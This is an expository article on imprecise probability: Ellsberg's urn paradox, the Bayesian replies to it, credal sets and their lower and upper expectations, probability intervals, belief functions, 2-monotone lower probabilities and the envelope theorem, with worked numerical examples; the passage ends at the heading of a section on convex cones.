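# Convex Sets of Probability Distributions and Convex Cones of Measures as Models of Ambiguous Belief

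## Why a single probability distribution may not be enough

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. In Bayesian theories of belief, a single distribution represents all of an agent's beliefs about how likely things are. The term "imprecise probability" covers models that use something less definite, most often a set of distributions. A credal set is a non-empty set of distributions that is closed and convex, meaning roughly that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Related models use convex cones of measures. A measure spreads mass over the outcomes, but the total need not be 1. Infra-Bayesianism, a more recent theory of belief and learning, also attaches a constant to each measure.

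All of these rest on a suspicion that a single distribution is often more definite than the agent's evidence warrants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of somebody who assigns a probability of 0.75 to more than four degrees of global warming by 2080, and who would struggle to explain why it isn't 0.7497. The urn example below makes a stronger case because the problem shows up in people's choices, whereas the warming example alone might only be an objection to too many decimal places.

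### One urn, two choices

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion that the bettor does not know. Someone draws one ball at random. The *outcome space* X is the set of possible outcomes, here {red, black, yellow}, and a distribution over X consists of three numbers r, b and y that add up to 1. If the urn contains k black balls, the distribution that matches its contents is

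$$r=\tfrac{1}{3},\qquad b=\tfrac{k}{90},\qquad y=\tfrac{60-k}{90},$$

where k can be anything from 0 to 60.

A *mixture* of two distributions is their weighted average, taken outcome by outcome. Mixing the all-black case (1/3, 2/3, 0) and the all-yellow case (1/3, 0, 2/3) in equal parts gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This is the right distribution for a bettor who knows that a fair coin decided between the two cases.

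A *gamble* f pays f(x) units of utility if outcome x happens. Its *expected value* is the average payoff weighted by probability, r·f(red) + b·f(black) + y·f(yellow). So the expected value of a bet that pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses is its probability of winning.

Around 1960, Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, asked his colleagues and seminar audiences to make two choices about this urn. The first was whether to bet on red or on black, and the second was whether to bet on red-or-yellow or on black-or-yellow. The most common answers were red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second.

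Suppose that a single distribution (r, b, y) explained both preferences. Preferring red to black means that r > b. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means that b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first inequality. The derivation does not use the fact that 30 balls are red, so the contradiction holds even if the bettor is badly mistaken about the urn's contents. The bettor's attitude to money does not matter either. If winning is worth u and losing is worth v, with u > v, a bet with probability p of winning has expected utility v + (u − v)p, which increases with p, so the ranking stays the same.

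The pattern also violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of expected utility. If two options have the same payoff in some event, changing that shared payoff should not change which option one prefers. Ellsberg's second choice is his first with the payoff on yellow raised from 0 to 1 for both options. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that no one could infer meaningful probabilities, even approximate ones, from such choices, but he found the behaviour deliberate and orderly.

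### What a set of distributions does with the same bets

Suppose instead that the bettor keeps every distribution with r = 1/3 and b between 0 and 2/3, so that y = 2/3 − b. Each bet now has a range of expected values.

| Bet | Expected value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

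A bettor who compares worst-case chances of winning (the rule called maximin expected utility) prefers red to black, 1/3 against 0, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, 2/3 against 1/3. This is Ellsberg's pattern. The contradiction came from cancelling y, but y does not cancel when worst cases are compared, because the bet on black does worst when the urn has no black balls and the bet on red-or-yellow does worst when it has 60. Adding a win on yellow therefore raises the worst case of the black bet from 0 to 2/3 but leaves that of the red bet at 1/3.

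The pattern can appear even if the bettor rules out part of the range. If b runs from b₁ to b₂, the worst case for black is b₁ and the worst case for red-or-yellow is 1 − b₂, so the pattern appears whenever b₁ < 1/3 < b₂. For example, a bettor who is confident that the urn has between 25 and 35 black balls will still show it. This agrees with Ellsberg's description of people who act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst". A minority of his subjects made the opposite choices, black and then red-or-yellow, which match the column of highest values. No single distribution fits those choices either.

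### Risk and ambiguity

A bet is *risky* if the bettor knows the probabilities of its outcomes, and *ambiguous* if the bettor knows them only in part or not at all. The bets on red and on black-or-yellow are risky, while those on black and on red-or-yellow are ambiguous. People commonly choose the risky bet both times.

Economists had drawn a distinction of this kind long before. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that one can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind that one cannot, which is why many writers call ambiguity Knightian uncertainty. His example was a manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging his works. The decision is so nearly unique that no class of similar cases exists from which to take a frequency. The manufacturer forms an estimate anyway, and he also forms a view of how far to trust it, and Knight thought that his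 action depends as much on the second as on the first. (Curiously, Knight did not carry this over to urns. A man who knows only that an urn holds red and black balls would, he wrote, have to bet as if the chances were equal.)

In the same year the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguished the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours a conclusion, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. He explained that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. He too used a pair of urns, one with black and white balls in equal numbers and one with an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is a half for both urns, but the weight is greater for the first. Ellsberg read Keynes only after finishing his own article.

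### Reasons for using a set

The first reason, which draws on Keynes's distinction, is that the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and someone who has never seen it tossed may both give heads a probability of 0.5. Sets of probabilities can represent this difference, with the single value 0.5 for the first person and the interval from 0 to 1 for the second. The width of the interval doesn't measure the amount of evidence, though. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the agent has more evidence than before but may well have a wide interval. Evidence can also be lacking about how events are related. If the probability of rain is 0.6, the probability of a train strike is 0.7, and nothing is known about how they are linked, then the probability of both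 is between 0.3 and 0.6, and any exact figure adds an assumption.

People can also lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Suppose someone cannot decide between a bet on black and a sure payment of 0.30. If she were indifferent, raising the payment to 0.31 would make her prefer it, but often she still cannot decide. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that adopting an exact preference in such cases can fail to give the evidence its due. On his approach, each consistent way of completing an agent's preferences yields a probability distribution, and the set of all these distributions represents her beliefs.

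The same gap appears with prices. Suppose a ticket costs 1/3 and pays 1 if the ball is black. The buyer's expected profit is b − 1/3 and the seller's is 1/3 − b, so under any single distribution, buying or selling (or both) looks acceptable. Across the full set of distributions, each side's expected profit ranges from −1/3 to 1/3, and an agent can reasonably decline both to buy and to sell.

Groups give a third reason. Two experts may each regard events A and B as independent, with the first giving both events a probability of 1/3 and the second giving both 2/3. Averaging their distributions gives A and B together a probability of 5/18, while the product of the averaged probabilities is 1/4. So the average treats the events as dependent, although neither expert does. Keeping both distributions preserves what the experts agree on. (The example is awkward for convex sets as well, since a convex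 set that contains both experts' distributions contains the average too.)

Finally, the principle of indifference, a common rule for representing ignorance, gives probabilities that depend on how the alternatives are divided. It assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to favor one over another. The 60 black or yellow balls have a total probability of 2/3, so black gets 1/3. But if the yellow balls come in two shades, pale and dark, the same 2/3 is divided among three kinds and black gets 2/9, although nobody has learned anything about how many black balls there are.

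Quantities with a continuous range raise the same problem. If we know only that X lies between 1 and 2, spreading probability evenly over X gives a probability of 1/2 that X is below 1.5. Spreading it evenly over 1/X, which carries the same information, gives 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a real example from climate science, where the two quantities are the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. The set of all distributions over X avoids the problem because it is the same set however we describe the quantity.

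### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian agent who does not know k can assign probabilities to its 61 possible values, which gives a distribution over distributions. For one draw, this second-order distribution reduces to an ordinary one, in which the probability of black is the expected number of black balls divided by 90. If the agent considers all 61 compositions equally likely, the expected number is 30, the distribution is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the agent is indifferent in both of Ellsberg's choices. An agent who expects fewer than 30 black balls should take red and then red-or-yellow, and one who expects more should take black and then black-or-yellow, so none of these agents shows Ellsberg's pattern.

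Yet the second-order distribution does reflect how much the agent knows. Suppose the first ball drawn is black and goes back into the urn. An agent who knew that there were exactly 30 black balls would keep a probability of 1/3 for black on the next draw, whereas the agent with 61 equally likely compositions would move to about 0.45. Philosophers call a probability's resistance to such changes *resiliency*, and a Bayesian can fairly claim that it captures much of what Keynes meant by weight. But resiliency gives no reason to prefer the well-understood bet today. A decision rule that favored resilient probabilities would depart from expected utility as much as rules based on sets of distributions do.

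Keynes thought it a mistake to explain weight as the probability of a probability. On his view a probability is relative to a body of evidence, and later evidence does not show that it was wrong. This objection has little force against the urn, where the number of black balls is a fact that one can have probabilities about. A more serious difficulty is how to choose the second-order probabilities. One even-handed choice is to make all 61 compositions equally likely, and another is to suppose that a fair coin decided the colour of each of the 60 balls. Both give black a probability of 1/3 on the first draw, but if a black ball is drawn and replaced, the probability of black on the next draw is 0.45 under the first choice and 0.34 under the second. Second-order probabilities therefore depend on how one divides up the possibilities, just as first-order probabilities do.

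The other half of the Bayesian reply is that Ellsberg's subjects were making an error. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, argued this in 1961 using a fair coin. Option A is a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black-or-yellow if it lands tails. Option B is a bet on black if the coin lands heads and on red-or-yellow if it lands tails. A subject with the common pattern prefers A's bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet whatever the colour of the ball, each option wins with probability 1/2, so it is hard to see a reason to prefer A.

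Ellsberg replied that the coin changes the problem, and lower expectations show how. Option B has a worst-case expectation of 1/2, while the worst cases of its two bets, 0 and 1/3, average only 1/6. The coin hedges because an urn that is bad for one bet is good for the other. The dispute is about whether preferences between bets should stay the same when a coin mixes the bets in this way. Expected-utility maximization requires that they do, but someone who cares about worst cases has a reason to reject that requirement.

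The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein instead suggest that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. This is plausible, since a bettor who thinks that someone will fill the urn against him arrives at exactly the four worst-case values in the table. The habit would explain the behaviour, but it would not justify it for an urn that nobody has rigged.

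Ellsberg put hypothetical questions to a hand-picked group, which suited his purpose of finding people who understood the axioms and still declined to follow them. Savage was one of them when Ellsberg tested him. Later experiments have often found the same pattern, though some found it less often than the literature suggests. This evidence shows that a single distribution misdescribes many careful people, but it cannot settle whether the pattern is rational. The case that these people are entitled to choose as they do has to rest on the reasons for sets given above.

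### From Keynes to Walley

Keynes had also claimed that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of probabilities cannot be ranked. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) compared him to a surveyor who gave a mountain hidden in mist a non-numerical height because he could not see whether it was taller than the others. The point is that failing to determine a number does not show that there isn't one.

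Some later work accepts that picture. The statistician I. J. Good wrote that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval of values, and many readers have taken him to mean that the agent has a precise probability function in a "black box" that she can consult only indirectly. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended sets of distributions from the 1970s on, rejected this view. He argued that an agent may see her own state of belief perfectly well and still decline to name a number, out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*). Ellsberg's urn supports Levi, because a bettor guided by a hidden distribution in the set would make choices consistent with it, and no single distribution is consistent with the pattern of choices Ellsberg described.

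Levi also required the set to be convex, arguing that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any compromise between them. The statistician Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) then combined the scattered results into a full theory of statistics and did much to make "imprecise probability" the usual name for the field. The basic quantities in that theory are expectations of gambles. The probability of an event is a special case, the expectation of a gamble that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise.

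## Credal sets and the lower expectations they define

The bettor in the urn example keeps every distribution with r = 1/3 and b anywhere from 0 to 2/3. A distribution over n outcomes is a list of n numbers, so it is a point in n-dimensional space, and all the distributions together form the *probability simplex*. The simplex is a line segment for two outcomes and a triangle for three, and each corner is a distribution that gives one outcome probability 1. The bettor's set is a line segment across the triangle, parallel to the side joining the black and yellow corners.

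### Closed and convex sets

A credal set is a non-empty, closed and convex set of distributions. A set is *convex* if, for any members p and q and any weight w between 0 and 1, it also contains the mixture wp + (1 − w)q. In the triangle, this means the line segment between any two members lies within the set. A set is *closed* if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members, or equivalently, if it contains its boundary.

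| Set of distributions | Credal set? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A single distribution | Yes | Its only mixture is itself |
| The whole simplex | Yes | Mixtures and limits of distributions are distributions |
| The urn set, r = 1/3 | Yes | A line segment with both its ends |
| All with p(a) ≥ p(b) | Yes | The inequality survives mixing and limits |
| All with p(a) > p(b) | No | Not closed: members come as close as one likes to p(a) = p(b) |
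| The 61 distributions that match a possible urn | No | Not convex: mixing the urns with 0 and 1 black balls gives half a ball |
| All that make two coin tosses independent | No | Not convex: mixing "both heads" with "both tails" links the tosses |
| All that give each of two exclusive outcomes at least 0.6 | No | Empty |

Usage of the term "credal set" varies. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, applies it to any set of distributions and adds that people usually, though not always, use a convex set.

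### Corners and constraints

An extreme point of a credal set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. The urn set has two, the all-black case (1/3, 2/3, 0) and the all-yellow case (1/3, 0, 2/3). A disc inside the triangle has infinitely many, since every point on its rim is extreme. The *convex hull* of a collection of distributions is the set of all their mixtures. When there are finitely many outcomes, every credal set is the convex hull of its extreme points, so the extreme points completely describe the set.

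If the list is finite, the set is a *polytope* and its extreme points are its *vertices*. As Škulj recalls in *Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities* (2022), a polytope is also the set of points that satisfy some finite list of linear inequalities (an equation counts as two). For the urn, the inequalities are r ≥ 1/3, r ≤ 1/3, and those that make (r, b, y) a distribution.

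A football example in Walley's *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999) shows how to get from one description to the other. Someone judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, that a win is at least as probable as a draw, and that a draw is at least as probable as a loss. With W, D and L for the three probabilities, the constraints are

$$W\le\tfrac12,\qquad W\ge D,\qquad D\ge L.$$

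Each inequality cuts the triangle along a line, and a vertex of the set must lie where two such lines cross. Treating the first and second inequalities as equations gives (1/2, 1/2, 0), the first and third give (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and the second and third give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Each point also satisfies the remaining inequality, so all three are vertices. The sides of the simplex are also constraints, but they add no further vertices. The judgements therefore describe a smaller triangle inside the simplex.

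For larger problems the conversion can be impractical. Cozman, da Rocha and de Campos, in *Computing with Sets of Probability Measures*, describe a chain of four yes-or-no variables, each depending on the one before it, with an interval for every probability. Under one definition of independence, the resulting credal set has more than 6 million extreme points, even with just 16 joint outcomes.

### Lower and upper expectations

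Let p(f) stand for the expected value of the gamble f under the distribution p. The lower and upper expectations of f for a credal set C are

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min_{p\in C}p(f),\qquad \overline{E}(f)=\max_{p\in C}p(f).$$

The minimum exists because C is closed and p(f) varies continuously with p. The *lower probability* of an event is the lower expectation of a gamble that pays 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, so the worst-case chances of winning in the urn table were lower probabilities. Credal sets range from a single distribution, for which the lower and upper expectations of each gamble are equal, to the whole simplex, for which the lower expectation of each gamble is its smallest payoff.

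Either function determines the other. The largest value of p(f) is minus the smallest value of p(−f), so the upper expectation of f is minus the lower expectation of −f. Walley calls a lower expectation a *lower prevision* and interprets it as the upper limit on the price the agent would pay for f. He interprets the upper expectation as the lower limit on the price at which she would sell it.

If linear constraints describe C, finding a lower expectation is a *linear program*, which means minimizing a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, has an example that is small enough to do by hand. Jack, a game-show contestant, is about to draw a ball from an urn with green, red and black balls. Three prizes depend on the colour, in thousands of euros:

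| Prize | Green | Red | Black | Jack's highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| f₂ | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| f₃ | 2 | 3 | 4 | ? |

Jack's two prices act as constraints on the probabilities (g, r, b) of the colours. The least that he should be ready to pay for f₃ is the solution of

$$\text{minimize } 2g+3r+4b\quad\text{subject to}\quad 10g+5r\ge5,\quad 5r+9b\ge4,$$

where g, r and b are non-negative and add up to 1. The set has four vertices: (0, 1, 0), (1/5, 4/5, 0), (5/9, 0, 4/9) and (1/2, 0, 1/2). At these f₃ has expected values of 3, 2.8, about 2.89, and 3, so its lower expectation is 2.8.

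Comparing vertices is enough to find the minimum because any p in C is a mixture of extreme points. The expected value p(f) is then the average of their expected values with the same weights, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest of those values. Points that are not extreme may tie for the minimum, as happens when every point on an edge attains it.

We can also confirm the answer without knowing the vertices. Whatever the colour, f₃ pays at least 2.8 + 0.2(f₂ − 4), which is 2 on green, 3 on red and 3.8 on black. Every distribution in the set gives f₂ − 4 an expected value of at least 0, so it gives f₃ an expected value of at least 2.8. Duality provides a check of this kind for every linear program. Here it means that someone who would pay 4 for f₂ has, in effect, already agreed to pay 2.8 for f₃.

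The vertex that gives the minimum depends on the gamble, as it did for the bets on the urn. Škulj studies the *normal cone* of a vertex, which is the set of gambles for which that vertex gives the minimum. Within one normal cone, lower expectations add like ordinary expectations, but they may not add for gambles from different cones. For example, the bets on black and on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, but their sum has a lower expectation of 2/3.

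Any non-empty set of distributions, convex or not, has the same lower and upper expectations as its closed convex hull, if we take the greatest lower bound of p(f) where there is no minimum. Adding mixtures to the set cannot lower this bound, again because the expected value of a mixture is an average. Adding limits cannot lower it either, because expected values vary continuously. For example, the 61 possible urns give every gamble the same bounds as the full line segment.

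Walley infers that convexity has no practical significance so long as behaviour depends on the set alone, but critics object for reasons discussed in a later section. Closing a set loses a small distinction. If a is judged more probable than b, a bet on a has a higher expectation than a bet on b under every distribution in the set. Closing the set weakens the judgement to "at least as probable", so the two bets have equal expectations under some distributions. The lower expectation of swapping the bet on b for the bet on a is 0 in both cases.

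### Where credal sets come from

A credal set can be built from a list of distributions, such as the opinions of several experts, by taking their convex hull. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) deals with a machine learning case, where a classifier returns the convex hull of several models' predictions instead of a single distribution over the labels.

Jack's prices and the football judgements are *expectation constraints*, meaning that each requires some gamble to have an expected value of at least some number. Comparisons of probability also fit this form, because "a is at least as probable as b" means that a gamble paying 1 on a and −1 on b has an expected value of at least 0. For "a is at least twice as probable as b", the gamble pays −2 on b instead. Every polytope in the simplex arises from finitely many such constraints, since any linear inequality on the probabilities is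 a bound on the expected value of some gamble.

*Probability intervals* are a more restricted kind of constraint that places a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the probability of each single outcome. *The intersection probability* (2022) explains that the lower bounds alone define one simplex, the upper bounds alone define another, and the credal set is where the two overlap. With three outcomes, the simplices are triangles that point in opposite directions, so the overlap has at most six vertices.

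Not every list of intervals makes sense. Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki (2008), in *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, give the conditions. At least one distribution fits the intervals if the lower bounds add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. For every bound to be one that some distribution in the set actually reaches, each outcome x must also satisfy

$$u(x)+\sum_{y\ne x}l(y)\le1\qquad\text{and}\qquad l(x)+\sum_{y\ne x}u(y)\ge1.$$

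Suppose that the bettor gives red the exact value 1/3 but carelessly lets black range from 0 to 1. The upper bound for black plus the lower bounds for red and yellow is then 4/3, which is too much, and the cure is to reduce the bound on black to 2/3. Once the bounds are tight, the lower probability of any event A is

$$\underline{P}(A)=\max\Big(\sum_{x\in A}l(x),\;1-\sum_{x\notin A}u(x)\Big).$$

For black-or-yellow in the urn this is the larger of 0 and 1 − 1/3, so 2/3, as in the earlier table.

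Another way to build a set is to take a distribution p₀ that one mostly trusts and allow for some error. The *contamination* model consists of all mixtures (1 − δ)p₀ + δq, where q can be any distribution at all and δ might be the share of the data that one suspects of being corrupt. An adversary who controls q would put all of it on the worst outcome, so

$$\underline{E}(f)=(1-\delta)\,p_0(f)+\delta\min_x f(x).$$

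The set is a shrunken copy of the simplex. If p₀ is uniform on three outcomes and δ = 1/4, its vertices are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). Cozman and his co-authors use the example of a *total variation neighbourhood*, which instead contains the distributions whose probability for every event is within some small distance of p₀'s.

*Belief functions* suit evidence that is incomplete. They distribute mass over sets of outcomes, where the mass m(E) is the probability that the evidence narrows the outcome down to the set E and no further. The masses are non-negative and add up to 1. In the urn, {red} has mass 1/3 and {black, yellow} has mass 2/3. The credal set contains every distribution that results from sharing out each set's mass among its own members, and in the worst case all of E's mass goes to the member with the lowest payoff. This is the reasoning behind a formula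 that Martin gives in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* (2022):

$$\underline{E}(f)=\sum_{E}m(E)\min_{x\in E}f(x).$$

The lower probability of an event A is the total mass of the sets that lie inside A, and its upper probability is the total mass of the sets that overlap A. Each vertex of the credal set comes from an ordering of the outcomes, by assigning the mass of every set to whichever of its members comes first in that ordering. There are n! orderings of n outcomes, so there are at most n! vertices, and often far fewer because different orderings give the same distribution.

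### Which families include which

Destercke et al. call one family a special case of another if the second can produce every credal set that the first can. By this definition, contamination models are special cases of both probability intervals (with l(x) = (1 − δ)p₀(x) and u(x) = l(x) + δ) and belief functions (with mass (1 − δ)p₀(x) on each single outcome and mass δ on the set of all outcomes).

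Neither of those two larger families includes the other. Miranda's lecture has a set with vertices (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), obtained by bounding each outcome's probability between 0.2 and 0.4. A belief function with the same lower probabilities would need mass 0.2 on each single outcome and 0.2 on each pair. These masses total 1.2, so the set of all three outcomes would need mass −0.2. Conversely, the belief function with mass 1/2 on {a, b} and 1/2 on {c, d} defines a set in which every distribution gives {a, b} probability exactly 1/2. The tightest intervals for this set bound each outcome's probability between 0 and 1/2, but they also admit the distribution that gives a and b probability 1/2 each.

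Two other common models are special cases of belief functions. A *p-box* bounds cumulative probabilities, such as the chance that a flood stays below each possible height. A *possibility measure* corresponds to masses on nested sets, each inside the next.

As Chau, Caprio and Muandet note in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), contamination models, belief functions and probability intervals all have lower probabilities that are *2-monotone*, meaning that for all events A and B,

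$$\underline{P}(A\cup B)+\underline{P}(A\cap B)\ge\underline{P}(A)+\underline{P}(B).$$

Not all credal sets have this property. In one of Walley's examples, two tosses of a coin each have probability 1/2 of landing heads, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The credal set has two extreme points, one under which the tosses always agree and one under which they always differ. "Heads on the first toss" and "heads on the second" each have lower probability 1/2. "At least one head" also has lower probability 1/2, because the tosses may always agree, and "two heads" has lower probability 0, because they may always differ. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1/2 and the right side is 1.

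Walley reports that most of the lower probabilities he meets in applications are not 2-monotone, while Miranda says that almost all models in the literature are. Both can be right, because researchers favour families of models that are easy to handle, and people's judgements about a real problem need not fit those families.

The convenience is considerable, because a 2-monotone lower probability comes with a standard way of turning bounds on events into bounds on gambles. The *Choquet integral* of a gamble f is

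$$\min f+\int_{\min f}^{\max f}\underline{P}(f\ge t)\,dt,$$

where P̲(f ≥ t) is the lower probability that f pays at least t. Applied to an ordinary distribution, it gives the ordinary expected value. Applied to the number of heads in Walley's example, it gives the lower probability of at least one head plus that of two heads, 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. Yet every distribution in the set makes the expected number of heads exactly 1. In general the Choquet integral is never higher than the lower expectation, but it can be too low.

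### Why bounds on events are not enough

Even for three outcomes, where every lower probability that comes from a credal set is 2-monotone, something can go missing. Let the outcomes be a, b and c, and compare two credal sets. The first contains every distribution under which a is at least as probable as b. Its vertices are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). The second contains every distribution with p(b) ≤ 1/2, and it has these three vertices and also (0, 1/2, 1/2). The lowest and highest probabilities of every event are the same for both:

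| Event | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| a or b | 0 | 1 |
| a or c | 1/2 | 1 |
| b or c | 0 | 1 |

The gamble that pays 1 on a, −1 on b and nothing on c has expected values 1, 0 and 0 at the three shared vertices, so its lower expectation in the first set is 0. At the extra vertex its expected value is −1/2, which is its lower expectation in the second set. Accepting the gamble is equivalent to giving up a bet on b in return for a bet on a. Of the two agents, only the one with the first set knows that this exchange has no expected loss under any distribution she takes seriously.

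A bound on an event's probability appears in the triangle as a line parallel to one of the sides, since a bound on two outcomes together is also a bound on the third. The edge where p(a) = p(b) runs from the c corner to the middle of the opposite side, so it is not parallel to any side. Bounds on events can therefore only describe the smallest shape that contains the first set and whose edges are parallel to the triangle's sides, which is the second set.

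When a lower probability is 2-monotone, its Choquet integral equals the lower expectation for the largest credal set with the given bounds on events. Smaller sets with the same bounds may have higher lower expectations. Chau and his co-authors state the equality for every 2-monotone lower probability without restricting it to the largest set. Here both sets have the same 2-monotone lower probability, and the integral is −1 + 1/2 + 0 = −1/2, which equals the lower expectation for the second set but not for the first.

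Walley used the football judgements to make the same point. They imply that the probability of a win lies between 1/3 and 1/2, that of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3. If we keep only these intervals, the triangle grows into a pentagon with two extra vertices, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (5/12, 1/4, 1/3). A gamble that pays 1 on a win and −1 on a draw has a lower expectation of 0 for the triangle but −1/6 for the pentagon, because the intervals do not preserve the judgement that a win is at least as probable as a draw.

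For a single distribution on n outcomes, the probabilities of the outcomes determine the expected value of every gamble, because expected values are additive. Lower expectations need not be additive, so even a complete list of lower probabilities (one for each of the 2ⁿ − 2 events that are neither impossible nor certain) may not determine the lower expectation of a gamble.

### The envelope theorem

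Knowing the lower expectation of every gamble, on the other hand, is enough to recover the set. The *envelope theorem* also specifies which functions on gambles are lower expectations of some credal set. They are exactly the functions E̲ with four properties, where f and g are any gambles and c is any constant:

- *Monotone*: if f pays no more than g at every outcome, then E̲(f) ≤ E̲(g).
- *Superadditive*: E̲(f + g) ≥ E̲(f) + E̲(g).
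- *Positively homogeneous*: E̲(λf) = λE̲(f) for every number λ ≥ 0.
- *Additive in constants*: E̲(f + c) = E̲(f) + c.

Credal sets and functions of this kind correspond one to one. The second and third properties together imply that E̲ is concave, a weaker condition that matters for infra-Bayesianism.

Walley and Miranda use a shorter, equivalent list: superadditivity, homogeneity, and E̲(f) ≥ min f, where min f is the smallest payoff of f. The shorter list implies that E̲(c) = c for constants, because E̲(c) ≥ c, E̲(−c) ≥ −c, and superadditivity gives E̲(c) + E̲(−c) ≤ E̲(0) = 0. Additivity in constants then follows by adding c to a gamble and subtracting it again. Monotonicity follows because, if g ≥ f, then g is f plus a gamble that never pays less than 0. Conversely, f never pays less than the constant min f, so monotonicity gives E̲(f) ≥ min f.

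Lower expectations have the four properties. For superadditivity, let p be the distribution in the credal set that gives f + g its lowest expected value. That value is p(f) + p(g), and neither term can be lower than the minimum for its own gamble, so the lower expectation of f + g is at least the sum of the lower expectations of f and g. The inequality is strict when no single distribution in the set minimizes both gambles, as with the bets on black and yellow.

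It is harder to show that any function with these properties comes from a set of distributions. The proof uses the fact that a flat surface (a *hyperplane*) can always separate an open convex set from a point outside it. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) traces the finite case to Minkowski's version of this fact. Let C be the set of all distributions p with p(f) ≥ E̲(f) for every gamble f. We need to show that, for any gamble f₀, some p in C satisfies p(f₀) = E̲(f₀).

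1. Let D be the set of gambles g with E̲(g) > 0, which are roughly those that the agent would want to accept. Superadditivity and homogeneity make D convex and closed under multiplication by positive numbers. It is also open, and it contains every gamble whose payoffs are all positive.
2. Let h be the gamble f₀ − E̲(f₀). By additivity in constants, E̲(h) = 0, so h is not in D.
3. A hyperplane therefore separates h from D. In other words, there is a linear function φ, not zero everywhere, with φ(g) ≥ φ(h) for every g in D. If φ(g) were negative for some g in D, a large enough multiple of g would break this inequality, so φ(g) ≥ 0 throughout D. Multiplying g by numbers close to 0 shows that φ(h) ≤ 0.
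4. A linear function of gambles is a weighted sum of their payoffs. Since φ is never negative for gambles with positive payoffs, none of its weights is negative. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into a distribution p.
5. For any gamble f and any small ε > 0, the gamble f − E̲(f) + ε is in D, so p(f) ≥ E̲(f) − ε. As ε can be as small as we like, p(f) ≥ E̲(f), and p is in C. Because p(h) ≤ 0, we also have p(f₀) ≤ E̲(f₀), so the two are equal.

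A second separation argument shows that only one credal set defines a given lower expectation E̲. If a distribution q lies outside the credal set C, a hyperplane strictly separates q from C, because C is closed and convex. The hyperplane's coefficients are the payoffs of a gamble f, chosen so that q(f) is lower than p(f) for every p in C. So q fails the test q(f) ≥ E̲(f), and the distributions that pass it for every gamble are exactly the members of C. Without closedness and convexity, different sets can define the same lower expectation, as the 61 urns and the line segment do, or an open set and its closure.

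In the a, b, c example, the gamble that pays 1 on a and −1 on b separates the first set from the point (0, 1/2, 1/2), which no bet on an event could do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* compares the theorem with a result by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who assumed that an agent has one fair price for each bet, at which she would either buy or sell. If her prices are consistent, they determine a single probability distribution. The *Formal appendix* notes that if she has separate buying and selling prices, several sets of distributions can produce the same prices. These sets all have the same closed convex hull if she has a buying price for every gamble, but they can differ as much as the two sets above if she only has prices for bets on events.

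In practice, people state a few bounds and have to work out what follows from them. There may be no distribution that satisfies them all. In one of Miranda's examples, each of two possible outcomes has a lower probability of 0.6. Someone who priced bets this way would pay 0.60 for a bet on each outcome, 1.20 in total, and receive exactly 1, which is a *sure loss*. In another example, three outcomes have lower probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each pair has 0.6. Some distributions satisfy these bounds, but the bound of 0.1 is too low. The bounds on the pairs limit the second and third outcomes to at most 0.4 each, which leaves at least 0.2 for the first. To correct such bounds, we take the set of all distributions that satisfy them and compute its lower expectations, which Walley calls the *natural extension*. It contains exactly what the bounds imply. Jack's price of 2.8 for the third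 prize is an example.

The correspondence also holds for infinite outcome spaces, but separation then requires the Hahn–Banach theorem, and the sets may have to include distributions that are only *finitely additive*. The probabilities in such a distribution add up correctly for finitely many exclusive events but perhaps not for infinitely many. Miranda says that no satisfactory characterization exists for convex sets of ordinary, countably additive distributions.

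## Convex cones of payoffs and of measures

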